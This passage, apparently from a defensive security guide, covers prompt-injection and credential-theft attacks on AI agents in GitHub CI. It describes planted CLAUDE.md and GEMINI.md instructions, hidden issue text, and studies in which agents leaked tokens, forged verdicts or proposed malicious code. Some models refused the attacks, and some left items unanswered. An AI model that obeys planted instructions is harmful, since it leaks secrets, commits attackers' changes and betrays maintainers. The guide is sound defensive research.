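Sharma gives the number of compromised targets as four, five and six in different places. Some of the evidence is indirect, such as a step that took more than two minutes when it should have taken milliseconds. Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that was itself a target, says more than half of the targets were compromised. An Openwall advisory on the campaign (2026) lists the faults the attacker looked for, including workflows that ran strangers' code with elevated rights or didn't check who had started them.

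The two stolen tokens led to very different amounts of damage. Over 18 hours, the attacker opened six pull requests on awesome-go, a list of resources for the Go programming language and one of the most popular repositories on GitHub. The last two ran the attacker's code, and the final one sent the job token to the attacker's server. The token could commit to awesome-go and merge its pull requests, though the job was a quality check that needed neither permission. Sharma reports no commits made with the token, and the repository stayed intact.

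An attacker stole a personal access token from a workflow run in the repository of Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner. Nineteen minutes after the run, the attacker used the token to push a commit directly to the repository, bypassing review. According to the disclosure by Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, the attacker then made the repository private, renamed it and put an empty one in its place. The attacker also deleted years of releases and put a suspicious file into Trivy's editor extension on a public marketplace. A job token from the same run might well have expired by then, and it would not have given the attacker a user's control over the whole repository.

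In the spread model, awesome-go's job token had N = 0 because it couldn't write to any other repository. For Trivy's token, N was the number of other repositories that user could write to, which Sharma doesn't give. The attacker doesn't appear to have planted a self-spreading file with either token. In a later campaign, a group called TeamPCP used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy. Datadog Security Labs lists that campaign as a separate attack.

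Other attackers have used stolen credentials on a much larger scale. StepSecurity reports that in the Megalodon campaign of 18 May 2026, attackers put malicious workflows into more than 5,500 repositories within six hours. They targeted repositories with weak branch protection, where they could easily commit to a branch that would run the workflow. A chain with the spread number of 3.6 from the earlier example would need about seven generations to pass 5,500 repositories, and each generation would require agents to run and obey the malicious instructions.

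In October, two accounts pushed a workflow disguised as a security audit to repositories they could modify, including some that had been inactive for a decade. One was an Uber project, where an account still had write access because the account's owner had originally written the project. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* puts the number of repositories at "hundreds" in one sentence and "tens of thousands" in another, so the scale is uncertain. Socket, the company that found the attack, concluded that the attackers had listed everything the accounts could reach and didn't select by popularity.

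The next campaign, wfx-loot, started on 10 November. The attackers first opened a harmless pull request in each repository to test whether their stolen token could write there. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories tested. About a sixth of those pull requests went to repositories that the account didn't own but could reach as a collaborator or organisation member.

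Reported totals for wfx-loot vary because sources count different things. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 8,093 repositories with malicious commits between 10 and 12 November. They include 28 repositories of WebdriverIO, a website-testing tool, where the commits appeared under the name of the project's own bot. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives about 1,970 confirmed cases in which the malicious workflow ran and exposed credentials. The more than 60,000 repositories cited in some headlines are therefore mostly ones that the attackers only tested.

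Some of the stolen tokens in wfx-loot were unrelated to pipelines. Cybernews reports that GitHub had issued them to the hosting company Fly.io's application when users connected their accounts. The tokens let the application act as the user, so anyone who held one could do the same.

An automated release process also carried the campaign's malicious code into published versions of a Go module, but only in a workflow file. Help Net Security notes that Go builds never run such files, so installing the module didn't start the code. Counting every project that received a copy would therefore have overstated the damage.

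None of these three reports describes an agent following planted instructions. The attackers already had tokens with write access, so they did not need to manipulate an agent.

### The attempt to turn a reviewing agent

hackerbot-claw's attack on ambient-code/platform is the closest recorded case to the planted CLAUDE.md in the tidetable example. The project had an agent that reviewed pull requests automatically. The attacker opened one that replaced 109 lines of the project's CLAUDE.md with new instructions. These told the agent to add a line to the README, commit and push the change, and post a comment approving the pull request.

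The workflow's settings made the attack possible. The workflow used a trigger that supplies the repository's secrets to pull requests from forks, put the fork's files on the runner, and gave the job the right to commit. It also let any GitHub user start the agent. Sharma notes that the official examples for the Claude Code Action use none of these settings. The run logged a warning that the workflow was bypassing the usual check on the user's permissions, but continued.

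The planted file therefore got past the first two steps of the cycle, since it was on the runner and the agent loaded it as the project's guidance. The attack failed at the third step, when the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to follow the instructions and posted a warning about them in its review. The attacker then opened a second pull request that presented the instructions as the project's review policy. The model refused again and advised the maintainers not to merge.

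Sharma describes the model's detection as the only defence in the campaign that held. But the workflow also limited the agent to a few commands for reading issues and pull requests and posting comments. Under those limits, if the model had obeyed, the agent could have posted the false approval but could not have written files or pushed a commit. The model refused both times, so the attacks did not test whether the limits would hold.

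Two refusals are encouraging but too few to show how often this model would obey. A model that followed such instructions half the time would still refuse twice in a row one time in four. Even if the model had obeyed, the attack would not have spread to another repository, because the instructions were only to vandalise the README in the same repository, not to copy CLAUDE.md elsewhere. But if the maintainers had merged the pull request, later sessions of the project's own agents would have loaded the planted file.

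### What hidden text asks agents to do

The most systematic evidence on attempted attacks on AI agents comes from a census by Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text hidden from human readers, and found 2,281 items in which the hidden text addressed an AI agent. In about two-thirds of these, the text was a project's note to its own agents. Most of the rest restricted what agents could do or steered what they wrote, and 43 were attacks.

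Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project ran. Seventeen of these targeted a triage agent, five a CI agent and two a reviewing agent. The other 19 attacks addressed any agent that might read the item. In nine cases the attacker named the agent's real tools or output fields. These appear only in the project's workflow definitions, so the attacker must have read those first.

The attacks had three goals. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, followed some of the attacks in the offline replay described earlier, and the last column of the table shows how many.

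| Goal | Attacks | Example | Followed in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | An issue told a triage agent to copy its job token to where a later step could expose it | 4 |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | Issues told agents to star, follow and fork an account's repositories | 0 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | A note told a triage agent that the issue had already passed review | 4 |

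Stealing secrets was the most common goal. If a triage agent's token can commit and an attacker gets the agent to reveal it, the attacker can make commits himself without getting the agent to change a file. Forging a verdict can also matter if a workflow uses the agent's answer to decide whether to run a more powerful job.

One of the side jobs was an attempt to get code committed. The owner of a small game bot on the chat service Discord had a coding agent implement feature requests that the bot filed for its users. One user's request for a new command included a hidden instruction to award that user a million points each time the command ran, and to keep this secret during review. If the agent had obeyed, it would have been writing code, as its owner intended, but for the wrong purpose. The change would still have stayed in one repository.

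Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra, were the only models that obeyed none of the 43 attacks. A model that obeys several per cent of such attacks could still obey none in 43, and the test was effectively smaller than that because eleven of the attacks were nearly the same text. Opus returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet to 16. In those cases the attack failed, but the issue also went without a label or a review.

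The researchers ran every item again after removing the HTML comments, which hid the attacks, and no model obeyed an attack. That result was nearly inevitable, because the model no longer saw the instruction, and the researchers counted an action as obedience only if the model didn't also take it on the version without comments. The result confirms that the hidden text caused the behaviour. Removing comments doesn't help with an instruction file like the one at ambient-code/platform, where the planted text is in plain view.

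Nakibly and Babo left out 30 payloads that attackers had written for shell scripts in CI workflows, because no agent was involved. Those payloads relied on a script pasting a stranger's text into a command, the same kind of fault that hackerbot-claw exploited at Microsoft and Datadog.

### Whether any attack asked for a copy

Nakibly and Babo describe no attack in which an agent is told to copy the hidden text to another repository. They describe 12 of the 16 side jobs and list the other four only by repository and date, so those four could include such a request. They have published every finding, so other researchers can check.

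The recorded attack closest to a self-spreading change is a set of eleven issues that one account filed in its own repositories. Hidden text in the issues required any agent working on one to fork the repository before fixing the issue. An agent that obeyed would have copied the attacker's repository to another account. But a fork copies a repository's files and history, not its issues, so the copy would not have contained the hidden instruction for another agent to follow.

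At least one recorded instruction was for agents to write into other projects, but its purpose was advertising. The open-source project screenpipe included a hidden instruction for every agent to put the project's promotional header on files it created, "even outside screenpipe repo". Nakibly and Babo classify this as steering what an agent writes, not as an attack. Roughly 22 of the 374 items in that category, or about 6%, were promotional in some way.

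If a developer's agent reads the screenpipe instruction and obeys it when creating a file in tidetable, text from one project ends up in another, and the developer may commit it without noticing. Whether the text spreads further depends on what the header contains. In Yeung's experiment, the text that agents copied included the instruction to copy it, so the next agent could copy it again. Nakibly and Babo don't report that screenpipe's header repeats the instruction, and a header with only the advertisement wouldn't spread further.

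They also didn't measure how many agents followed screenpipe's request. A model might be more likely to add a licence header than to send a password to a stranger's server, since projects often ask for such headers and the request looks harmless. Their replay covered only the 43 attacks, so it didn't test this.

### How often attacks reach a project

Hidden attacks are rare compared with the volume of text that agents read. The census found about one hidden attack in every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. If attackers chose items at random, a project that received 1,000 items a year would receive one attack about every 3,300 years on average.

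Attackers don't choose at random. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Gemini CLI's own repository received four between March and August 2026. A prominent project with a public AI triage agent therefore has good reason to expect attempts, while a small library like tidetable is less likely to be attacked this way. Some of the attempts may have been security research. Six sent their data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, although a real attacker could use them too.

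The number of attacks didn't rise over the months that the researchers covered completely. They found 15 in June 2026, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. The June figure includes the 11 issues from one account, and with numbers this small, a single busy attacker can change the trend.

These figures leave out most of the places where a self-spreading change would probably be. The census covered only hidden text, and it excluded instruction files, code and commit messages. It would have missed the attack on ambient-code/platform, whose instructions were visible in a changed CLAUDE.md. It also covered only public repositories and a small sample of comments. The rate of one in 3.3 million is a lower bound on injection attempts and can't be used to estimate how often attackers plant instruction files.

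In Miasma and the later credential thefts, a single stolen token put tens or hundreds of repositories at risk, whether or not their owners were prominent. Florescu's five affected repositories included one with three stars, and the October attackers pushed to projects that nobody had touched for ten years. An attacker who targets an agent has to find a suitable project and write text for it, but an attacker with a stolen token can run a script on every repository in the token's list and has no reason to skip the small ones.

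### No confirmed case through an agent's own commit right

As of mid-November 2026, these sources contain no confirmed case of an agent in a CI pipeline following planted text and using its own commit rights to copy that text into another repository. Researchers have demonstrated each part of the cycle, and AgentHopper completed it on developers' machines, but the recorded attackers who reached many repositories used credentials they had stolen.

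Such a case could have happened without anyone recognising it. The wfx-loot attackers typically reverted their changes within a minute and deleted the workflow runs and logs, often leaving only a gap in the run numbers. An attacker working through an agent might do the same if the stolen or inherited token allowed it. Public searches also don't cover private repositories. Even where a malicious commit survives, its author field doesn't show whether an agent made it. SafeDep examined Miasma's commits closely and still could not say how they were made.

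Attackers may also have had little reason to try. An agent holding only a job token can't write to a second repository, and a model may refuse the instruction at each new step. A stolen personal access token immediately lets an attacker write to every repository its owner can. This is a guess about motives, and it could stop being true if stolen tokens became harder to get or if more projects gave their agents credentials that cover many repositories.

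For tidetable, the choice of credential matters even if the maintainers pick a model that never follows instructions from outsiders. If the agent runs in a workflow that also executes code from pull requests, an attacker can use that code to try to steal the token from the runner, as hackerbot-claw did at awesome-go and Trivy. If the token were a maintainer's personal access token, the attacker could also plant a file in harbourmap that its agent would load.

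## Limiting what the agent accepts as instructions

Before tidetable's maintainers decide what their agent may write, they can limit whose instructions it follows. If the agent never loads a planted file as guidance, the file is much less likely to spread, whatever credential the agent holds. To do this, the maintainers list each input the agent reads, who can write it, and how much authority the agent software (the program around the model, such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI) gives it.

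### Listing the inputs

For an agent that reviews pull requests and sorts issues on tidetable, the list might look like this.

| Input | Who can write it | How the agent software treats it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt in the workflow file | People with commit rights | As the operator's instructions |
| CLAUDE.md on main | People and agents with commit rights | As the project's instructions |
| CLAUDE.md in an unmerged pull request | Anyone with a GitHub account | As the project's instructions, if the software loads it from there |
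| Settings files that start programs | The same people as for CLAUDE.md | It acts on them directly, without asking the model |
| Titles, descriptions, comments and commit messages | Anyone with a GitHub account | As part of the task |
| Source files and test output | Anyone who can open a pull request | As the results of the agent's own commands |
| Issues and comments by other agents | Whoever wrote what those agents read | As part of the task |

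The unmerged CLAUDE.md is the worst entry, because a stranger can write it and the software may still present it as the project's own guidance.

The maintainers should also list where the agent's output goes. Wang and colleagues, who studied 1,033 AI-assisted actions, distinguish two kinds of flaw. In the first, a stranger's text reaches the agent's prompt and changes what the agent does. In the second, the text influences the agent's answer, which a later script in the workflow uses. The second kind can cause harm even when the agent has no tools.

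An attacker can also label text as coming from a trusted source. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes a test on a private copy of Gemini CLI's own repository, where an agent sorted new issues. The test issue contained a paragraph labelled as an additional instruction from GEMINI.md. The model followed the paragraph and published the workflow's test credentials in the issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Newer models often recognize that such a label is false. A real GEMINI.md doesn't need one, because the software identifies the file's text to the model as the project's guidance.

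### The same words in a description and in a file

The model has some chance of detecting an out-of-place instruction that a stranger writes in a pull request's description, which it receives along with the task. But if the software loads the same words from an instruction file, the model can't distinguish them from the owner's. Ignoring such files isn't a good general solution, because projects add them for the agent to follow.

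GitInject, the framework by Isbarov and colleagues, measures how much this matters. For each run, it creates a temporary public repository on GitHub, installs a workflow, inserts the planted text and triggers the workflow, for example by opening a pull request. When the workflow finishes, GitInject checks the outcome and deletes the repository. It uses GitHub's interface to look for traces of an attack, such as a credential in a comment. A second model decides whether a review has overlooked a flaw, since that requires judgement, and the researchers manually checked every verdict they reported.

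Researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows that used agents from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline). Most of the attacks tried to steal a credential or make a reviewing agent miss a flaw. One tried to list the owner's private repositories, and another to run up the owner's bill with the model provider. The researchers tested each attack on the workflows it suited, for a total of 23 combinations. In 15 of these, the attack worked on at least one model. At least one serious attack worked against each provider's agent. The researchers ran each test five times per model, and on GitHub the five runs always gave the same result.

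The following results by model exclude the attack on the owner's bill. Fewer attacks applied to the OpenAI workflow because it doesn't handle issues.

| Model | Attacks that worked from a description or issue | Attacks that worked from an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
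| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Seven of the nine models followed the instruction file. The researchers tested each of those seven with two attacks, placing identical text in the file and in the description. In ten of the 14 comparisons, the attack worked in the file but not in the description. In the other four, it worked in both.

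One Gemini test isolates the effect of where the text is planted. The text asked the agent to recover the key to its model provider. The attack failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models when the text was in the description, but succeeded in all of them when it was in GEMINI.md.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks in both places. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, resisted every attack in a description but obeyed the instructions in both planted files. A model that resists attacks in issues and descriptions may therefore still obey a planted instruction file. Isbarov and colleagues ran only two file attacks per model and don't claim a trend, and these models are older than those Nakibly and Babo replayed attacks on in November.

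The researchers had a model reword two of the attacks ten times each and ran every version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the versions in an instruction file worked and all the versions in a description failed, so unlucky wording doesn't explain the failures in descriptions.

The effect also appears outside GitHub. The researchers wrote similar Claude Code workflows for GitLab, which also hosts code, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both attacks succeeded in all five attempts on each site when placed in a file. When placed in a description, both failed every time on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, the attack that steals a credential worked from the description in all five attempts, and the one that misleads the reviewer worked in one of five. The agent there may have given the description and the file the same authority, but the researchers didn't confirm this. They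 tested only their own workflows, so the results don't cover GitLab's built-in agent.

### What a score of 0 out of 5 leaves open

Five failures in a row don't show that an attack never works. Isbarov and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating the range of true rates that fit a small sample. For no successes in n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

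For five runs this is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%, so an attack that works two times in five could have scored 0 out of 5. The agent in the earlier spread example, which was assumed to obey one time in five (s = 0.2), would pass a five-run test about one time in three. A tester would need 73 runs without a successful attack to bring the upper limit below 5%.

Larger tests suggest that the true success rate of attacks through text in ordinary inputs is low but above zero. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people attacked a range of agents. Attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.5% of conversations. Across all kinds of task, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5%. An attacker can open 100 issues for free, and if attempts are independent, 100 attempts at a 0.5% success rate have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

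The rates are much higher for text in files that the agent is supposed to obey. *Skill-Inject* (2026) planted extra instructions in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. Claude models, which did better than others, carried out between 41% and 52% of the planted instructions that could have been legitimate in some settings. The two studies used different attacks, so the gap between their rates doesn't measure the effect of location alone, but it is in the same direction as the results of the paired tests in GitInject.

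### What each defence stopped

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences in the workflow itself against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also ran five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks still done | Attacks that still worked | Which attacks those were |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All |
| Credentials not stored at checkout | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four misled reviews, theft of the Gemini key, running up the bill |
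| Restricted tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four misled reviews, running up the bill |
| Markdown files stripped | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks in descriptions, running up the bill |
| Trusted authors only | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |
| The first three defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One misled review, running up the bill |
| All four together | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |

The first defence changes one setting so that the checkout step doesn't leave the job token in a file on the runner. It had no drawbacks in this test, and the researchers recommend it for every workflow, with or without an agent. Restricting tools removes the shell commands that several attacks need, but it also prevents one ordinary task that needs the shell. Stripping deletes all .md files, the usual format for instruction files and documentation, before the agent starts.

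It is hard to prevent an attacker from running up the owner's bill, because the attack only needs the agent to start. The attacker fills a pull request description to GitHub's size limit and asks for a long answer. In the researchers' test, each such pull request cost the owner $1.11 if the agent complied and $0.32 if it refused.

The counts show which of the nine attacks a defence covers, not the rates a project should expect. With only five ordinary tasks, one failure changes the result by 20 percentage points.

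The author filter starts the agent only on pull requests from people on a trusted list. It gets a perfect score because all nine attacks in the test came from people who were not on the list. It would not stop the agent from loading a malicious instruction file that is already on main. Suppose harbourmap has such a filter, and tidetable's compromised agent has pushed a planted CLAUDE.md to harbourmap's main branch. When a trusted maintainer opens a pull request to fix a typo, the filter allows harbourmap's agent to start, and the agent loads the planted file from main.

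Copies of a file that spreads itself normally arrive through a credential that the project trusts, or a colleague merges them without noticing. Filtering instructions by author can stop a stranger from starting the first infection, but it can't stop the later ones.

Stripping markdown is the better of the two defences here, despite its worse score in the table, because it also removes a planted file that somebody has already merged. The agent then works without the project's guidance, but the maintainers can move the few rules it needs into the prompt in the workflow file. Stripping by file extension also misses other kinds of instruction. Isbarov and colleagues note that Gemini CLI can load custom commands from files in another format, and that the Claude Code Action supports custom tools written as programs. They didn't test either route.

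### Step 1: load instruction files from the protected branch

tidetable's maintainers can turn these results into four changes to their workflow. The most important is to load instruction files and settings only from main, and to protect main so that nobody can change it without review. A stranger's CLAUDE.md then reaches the agent as part of a proposed change, as it should.

The Claude Code Action adopted part of this rule to fix a vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public database of flaws, says that before version 1.0.74 an attacker could run any code on the runner by putting an .mcp.json file in a pull request. This settings file can name programs for the agent software to start as extra tools. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* traces the flaw to a combination of defaults: the action fetched the pull request's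 branch, loaded the project's settings from it and enabled every extra tool those settings named. The attack worked even if a trusted maintainer started the agent. The fixed version restores .mcp.json and the .claude folder from the base branch, which the pull request would merge into, before the agent runs. The OSV entry doesn't mention CLAUDE.md, so a maintainer should check that her version restores that file too.

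Some agent software has no such protection. The simpler claude-code-base-action, for example, doesn't restore anything, according to *Security*, the Claude Code Action's security page. The page recommends a layout that also works for other agents. The workflow fetches the base branch into the main working folder and, if the agent needs the stranger's proposed files, puts them in a subfolder. The agent starts in the main folder and can still read and compare the files in the subfolder.

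This layout is more dependable than deleting files by name. The software's vendor decides which files count as instructions and may add new ones in any release, so a list of names goes out of date. If the whole working folder comes from main, any new kind of instruction file comes from main too. The layout does not fully protect against software that also looks for instruction files in subfolders. The maintainers should test for this by putting a harmless instruction in the subfolder, such as a request to end each comment with a particular word.

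GitHub has applied the same principle to workflow files. *Copilot or Coconspirator*, an account of an attack on GitHub's coding agent, notes that the trigger supplying secrets to pull requests from forks now runs only the default branch's version of the workflow.

However, GitHub (2026) announced on 17 July 2026 that its own reviewing agent, Copilot code review, would read custom instructions from the pull request's branch instead of the base branch, so that developers could try out new instructions before merging them. The agent also began to read CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md. GitHub's guide to customising reviews describes the same behaviour and makes no exception for pull requests from outsiders.

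The stricter rule is inconvenient because a maintainer can't see how a new CLAUDE.md works until she has merged it. The risk is probably smaller for Copilot's reviewer than for an agent that can commit, because the reviewer mainly writes comments and GitHub put it behind a firewall by default in the same release. But the firewall doesn't work on self-hosted runners, and it doesn't stop the reviewer from being misled. Projects that use this reviewer should have a person read any pull request that changes an instruction file, and should not count Copilot's comments as a check on it.

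Loading instructions from branches inside the repository and distrusting only forks would let maintainers test new instructions, but it would also help a planted file spread. An agent with commit rights can create a branch inside the repository, so a copy of the file that the agent pushes there would count as trusted.

In the spread model, loading only from main lowers c, the chance that a copy lands where the next agent will load it, because agents no longer load copies from side branches or open pull requests. How much this helps depends on how easily a copy reaches main. In the earlier example, nine in ten copies did, and R was 3.6. If review let through only one in ten, R would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 40 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the chain would die out. Without that review, loading only from main changes little, because agents would trust a planted file once it was on main.

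### Step 2: remove hidden text

A maintainer who reads an issue before starting the agent should see the same text as the agent. *Security* states that the Claude Code Action removes HTML comments, invisible characters, hidden attributes and image alt text, but warns that attackers may find new ways to hide text. GitHub filters out HTML comments before passing an issue to its Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's website has also highlighted invisible characters since May 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks*.

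Removing comments stopped every attack in the census replay, but Nakibly and Babo point out that it also removes hidden notes that projects write for their own agents. Projects that rely on such notes, for instance in issue templates, can move them to the instruction file on the main branch.

The filter has to cover every way the agent gets text. Even if the workflow cleans an issue before putting it in the prompt, the agent may still receive the original, including its comments, if it can also fetch the issue with a command. The maintainers can remove that command or replace it with one that returns cleaned text.

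### Step 3: limit who can start the agent, and fix what it reads

By default, the Claude Code Action runs only when someone with write access starts it, and OpenAI's Codex Action has a similar rule. Each has a setting that lets anyone start it. Daelman calls the Claude action's setting extremely dangerous. In Aikido Security's tests, an attacker who could start a workflow with this setting on could almost always obtain a privileged job token, even when the agent found the attacker's text with its own tools instead of receiving it in the prompt.

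Maintainers need to be as careful about which programs can start the agent as about which people can. The Claude action doesn't run for bots unless the maintainers allow them, and *Security* warns that the action doesn't check an allowed bot's rights in the repository. tidetable's maintainers should list the bots they need by name, because if they allow all bots, anybody can create a GitHub application and use it to start the agent on a public repository. Strangers must be able to start some tasks, such as labelling issues. For these, *Security* advises giving the workflow little more than the right to edit issues.

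Even when a trusted person approves the text given to an agent, an attacker can change it before the agent reads it. *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes how an attacker could file a reasonable issue, wait for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot, and immediately replace the text with new instructions. The attacker could then restore the original and delete the altered version from the issue's history, so the maintainer might never see what the agent had read.

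The Claude action counters this with a time limit and is meant to ignore comments written or edited after the agent was started. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes how, despite this protection, a user who was not allowed to start the agent could still control text that it read after a maintainer had authorised the run. That run could edit files, commit and push. A safer design copies the issue at the moment of approval and gives the agent only that copy.

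Maintainers can also filter comments by author. The Claude action accepts a list of users whose comments it will pass to the model, which helps when a maintainer starts the agent on a discussion full of strangers' comments. But comments from a compromised agent on the list would still reach the model, and the author filter in GitInject has the same weakness.

### Step 4: limit the agent's tools

tidetable's triage agent needs to read an issue and set a label. If it has no command for writing files or pushing commits, an injected instruction to copy CLAUDE.md has nothing to work with. The maintainers should therefore list the tools the job needs and allow only those.

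Commands that look harmless can be enough for an attack. Google's published workflow for Gemini CLI allowed five shell commands that only read or print text. In GitInject, a planted GEMINI.md file got the agent to use one of them to search the runner's temporary files for the job token and post the result in its review. The Cline workflow in the same study didn't restrict its agent's tools, and any GitHub user could start it with a comment. An issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request got the agent to list the owner's private repositories. That list would also show an attacker where a planted file could go next.

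An agent without a shell may still be able to read credentials through its other tools. Microsoft found that the Claude Code Action hid credentials from shell commands but not from its file-reading tool, which could read the key to the model provider. Anthropic blocked this in May 2026.

Microsoft also describes an attempted attack on a public repository, a copy of a large documentation project, where an agent handled new issues. The agent could search files, read them and open pull requests. An attacker's issue asked for a diagnostic feature and gave step-by-step instructions. The agent found the right page and opened a pull request that added hidden code to it. If somebody had merged the pull request, the code would have run in readers' browsers. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the copy to practise. All three tools were reasonable for an agent that edits documentation, but together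 they let a stranger with no write access propose a harmful change in the agent's name.

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published in October 2025. Under this rule, a workflow should never do all of the following at once: process text from outsiders, have access to secrets or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. tidetable's triage agent reads strangers' issues and posts comments, so it breaks the rule if its runner also holds a valuable secret. In that case, its maintainers would remove the secret.

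If the agent needs a tool that writes, maintainers can limit how often it uses that tool. The Claude action can cap the number of calls to a script in each run, for example at two label changes. A similar cap on a script that writes to repositories would limit how many copies a single run could make. But an agent that implements features has to change files, so a list of allowed tools can't entirely prevent it from carrying out the planted file's instructions.

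### How the request changes the risk

A maintainer's request also affects how likely an agent is to act on planted content. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put malicious code in the test and configuration files of 20 real projects and gave a coding agent ordinary work there. They counted an attack as successful if the code sent a secret to their server. In 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, they varied the task, the phrasing of the request and the extra rules the agent received.

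| Task | Runs in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

When the agent had read the affected file, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of installation runs, so the difference was not only due to how often it came across the planted code. It warned the user in 11.3% of those test runs and 35.7% of those installation runs. In one project, the agent examined a configuration file before installing and noticed a suspicious command. When asked to run that project's tests, it treated the planted file as part of the test setup and ran it. Running tests was also the riskiest task with GPT-5.5, the coding agent OpenCode, and Claude Code, which resisted the attacks best overall.

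The phrasing of the request mattered less. Very short, incomplete requests lowered the attack's success rate by about five percentage points. The paper gives two conflicting explanations for this, first that the agent explored the project more thoroughly and later that it did less. The two runs it describes in detail support the second, since the agent given the short request made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the tests that contained the malicious code. Vague requests are therefore not a defence, because they make the agent safer only by making it check less of its own work.

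These attacks used code that an ordinary test script would also have run, and the agents worked without human approval, in isolated containers rather than in CI. The rates therefore don't show how often an agent would obey a planted CLAUDE.md, but they give tidetable's maintainers a reason to be stricter with an agent that fixes failing tests than with one that labels issues. If the tests come from a stranger's pull request, the job that runs them should have no credentials that the code could steal.

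When Zhu and colleagues added security rules to their agent's instructions, the agent warned more often, but this didn't reliably reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. In *Skill-Inject*, a written warning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made almost no difference to GPT-5.1-Max. Microsoft still recommends naming the agent's one job in the prompt and stating that issues, comments and file contents are data from untrusted authors. This takes a few minutes and may stop simple attacks. It should come after the other four steps, because it works only if the model follows the prompt.

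## Choosing the agent's credential and its permissions

An agent may still follow a stranger's instructions after its maintainers have filtered its inputs and restricted its tools. The damage then depends mostly on its credential. Before choosing a credential, tidetable's maintainers should decide whether any of their agents needs to commit.

### Whether to grant a commit right at all

Christine Lemmer-Webber, who works on secure free software at Spritely, advises free-software developers not to rely on AI agents for coding or review. In *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, from March 2026, she predicted that the first AI agent worm would start in an open-source project that uses such agents and would spread with the credentials it found there. She expects it to vary its technique between attacks, which would make it hard to detect.

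Her argument rests on the idea of a confused deputy, a program that has authority and can be tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. She thinks agents are confused deputies by nature and therefore hard to sandbox. A sandbox can keep tidetable's agent away from the rest of the machine, but it can't take away a commit right the agent needs for its work.

Part of her prediction has come true. The Hades worm, which appeared three months later, spread using tokens it found on developers' machines. But it was an ordinary program that used agents' configuration files and didn't need a model to decide anything.

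A project that follows her advice also gives up triage and review agents, although neither needs commit rights. It also stays exposed to stolen tokens, which attackers have used against thousands of projects without involving an agent.

Her argument also supports giving agents narrow rights. If tidetable's triage agent can only edit issues, a stranger who tricks it can do no more than that, provided the runner holds nothing else worth stealing. This is one of the reasons GitHub gives for making the agent read-only by default in its Agentic Workflows and having a separate job handle writes.

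For tidetable, an agent that labels issues without a commit right seems a reasonable risk. The case for an agent that fixes failing tests is weaker, because a small library has few failures and the agent could post its fix as a comment for a maintainer to commit. A project with hundreds of failures a week has more to gain from letting the pipeline commit, but if its maintainers allow this, they need to make the commit right as narrow as they can.

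### Comparing the credentials

A pipeline on GitHub can commit with a job token, an app token, a personal access token or a deploy key. A deploy key is a cryptographic key that GitHub attaches to one repository instead of to a person.

| Credential | Repositories it can reach | Lifetime | Can it change workflow files? | Do its pushes start workflows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job token | The one running the workflow | Until the job ends, up to 6 hours on GitHub's runners and 24 on self-hosted ones | No | No |
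| App token | Some or all of those where the app is installed | 1 hour | Only if the app has that permission | Yes |
| Personal access token, classic | All that the user can reach | Until its expiry date, if it has one | Only if the user grants it | Yes |
| Personal access token, fine-grained | Those the user selects | Until its expiry date, if it has one | Only if the user grants it | Yes |
| Deploy key with write access | One | No expiry | Yes | Yes |

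The job token is the safest of these for most agents. GitHub creates a new one for every job, so nobody has to store it, and a thief has at most a few hours to use it.

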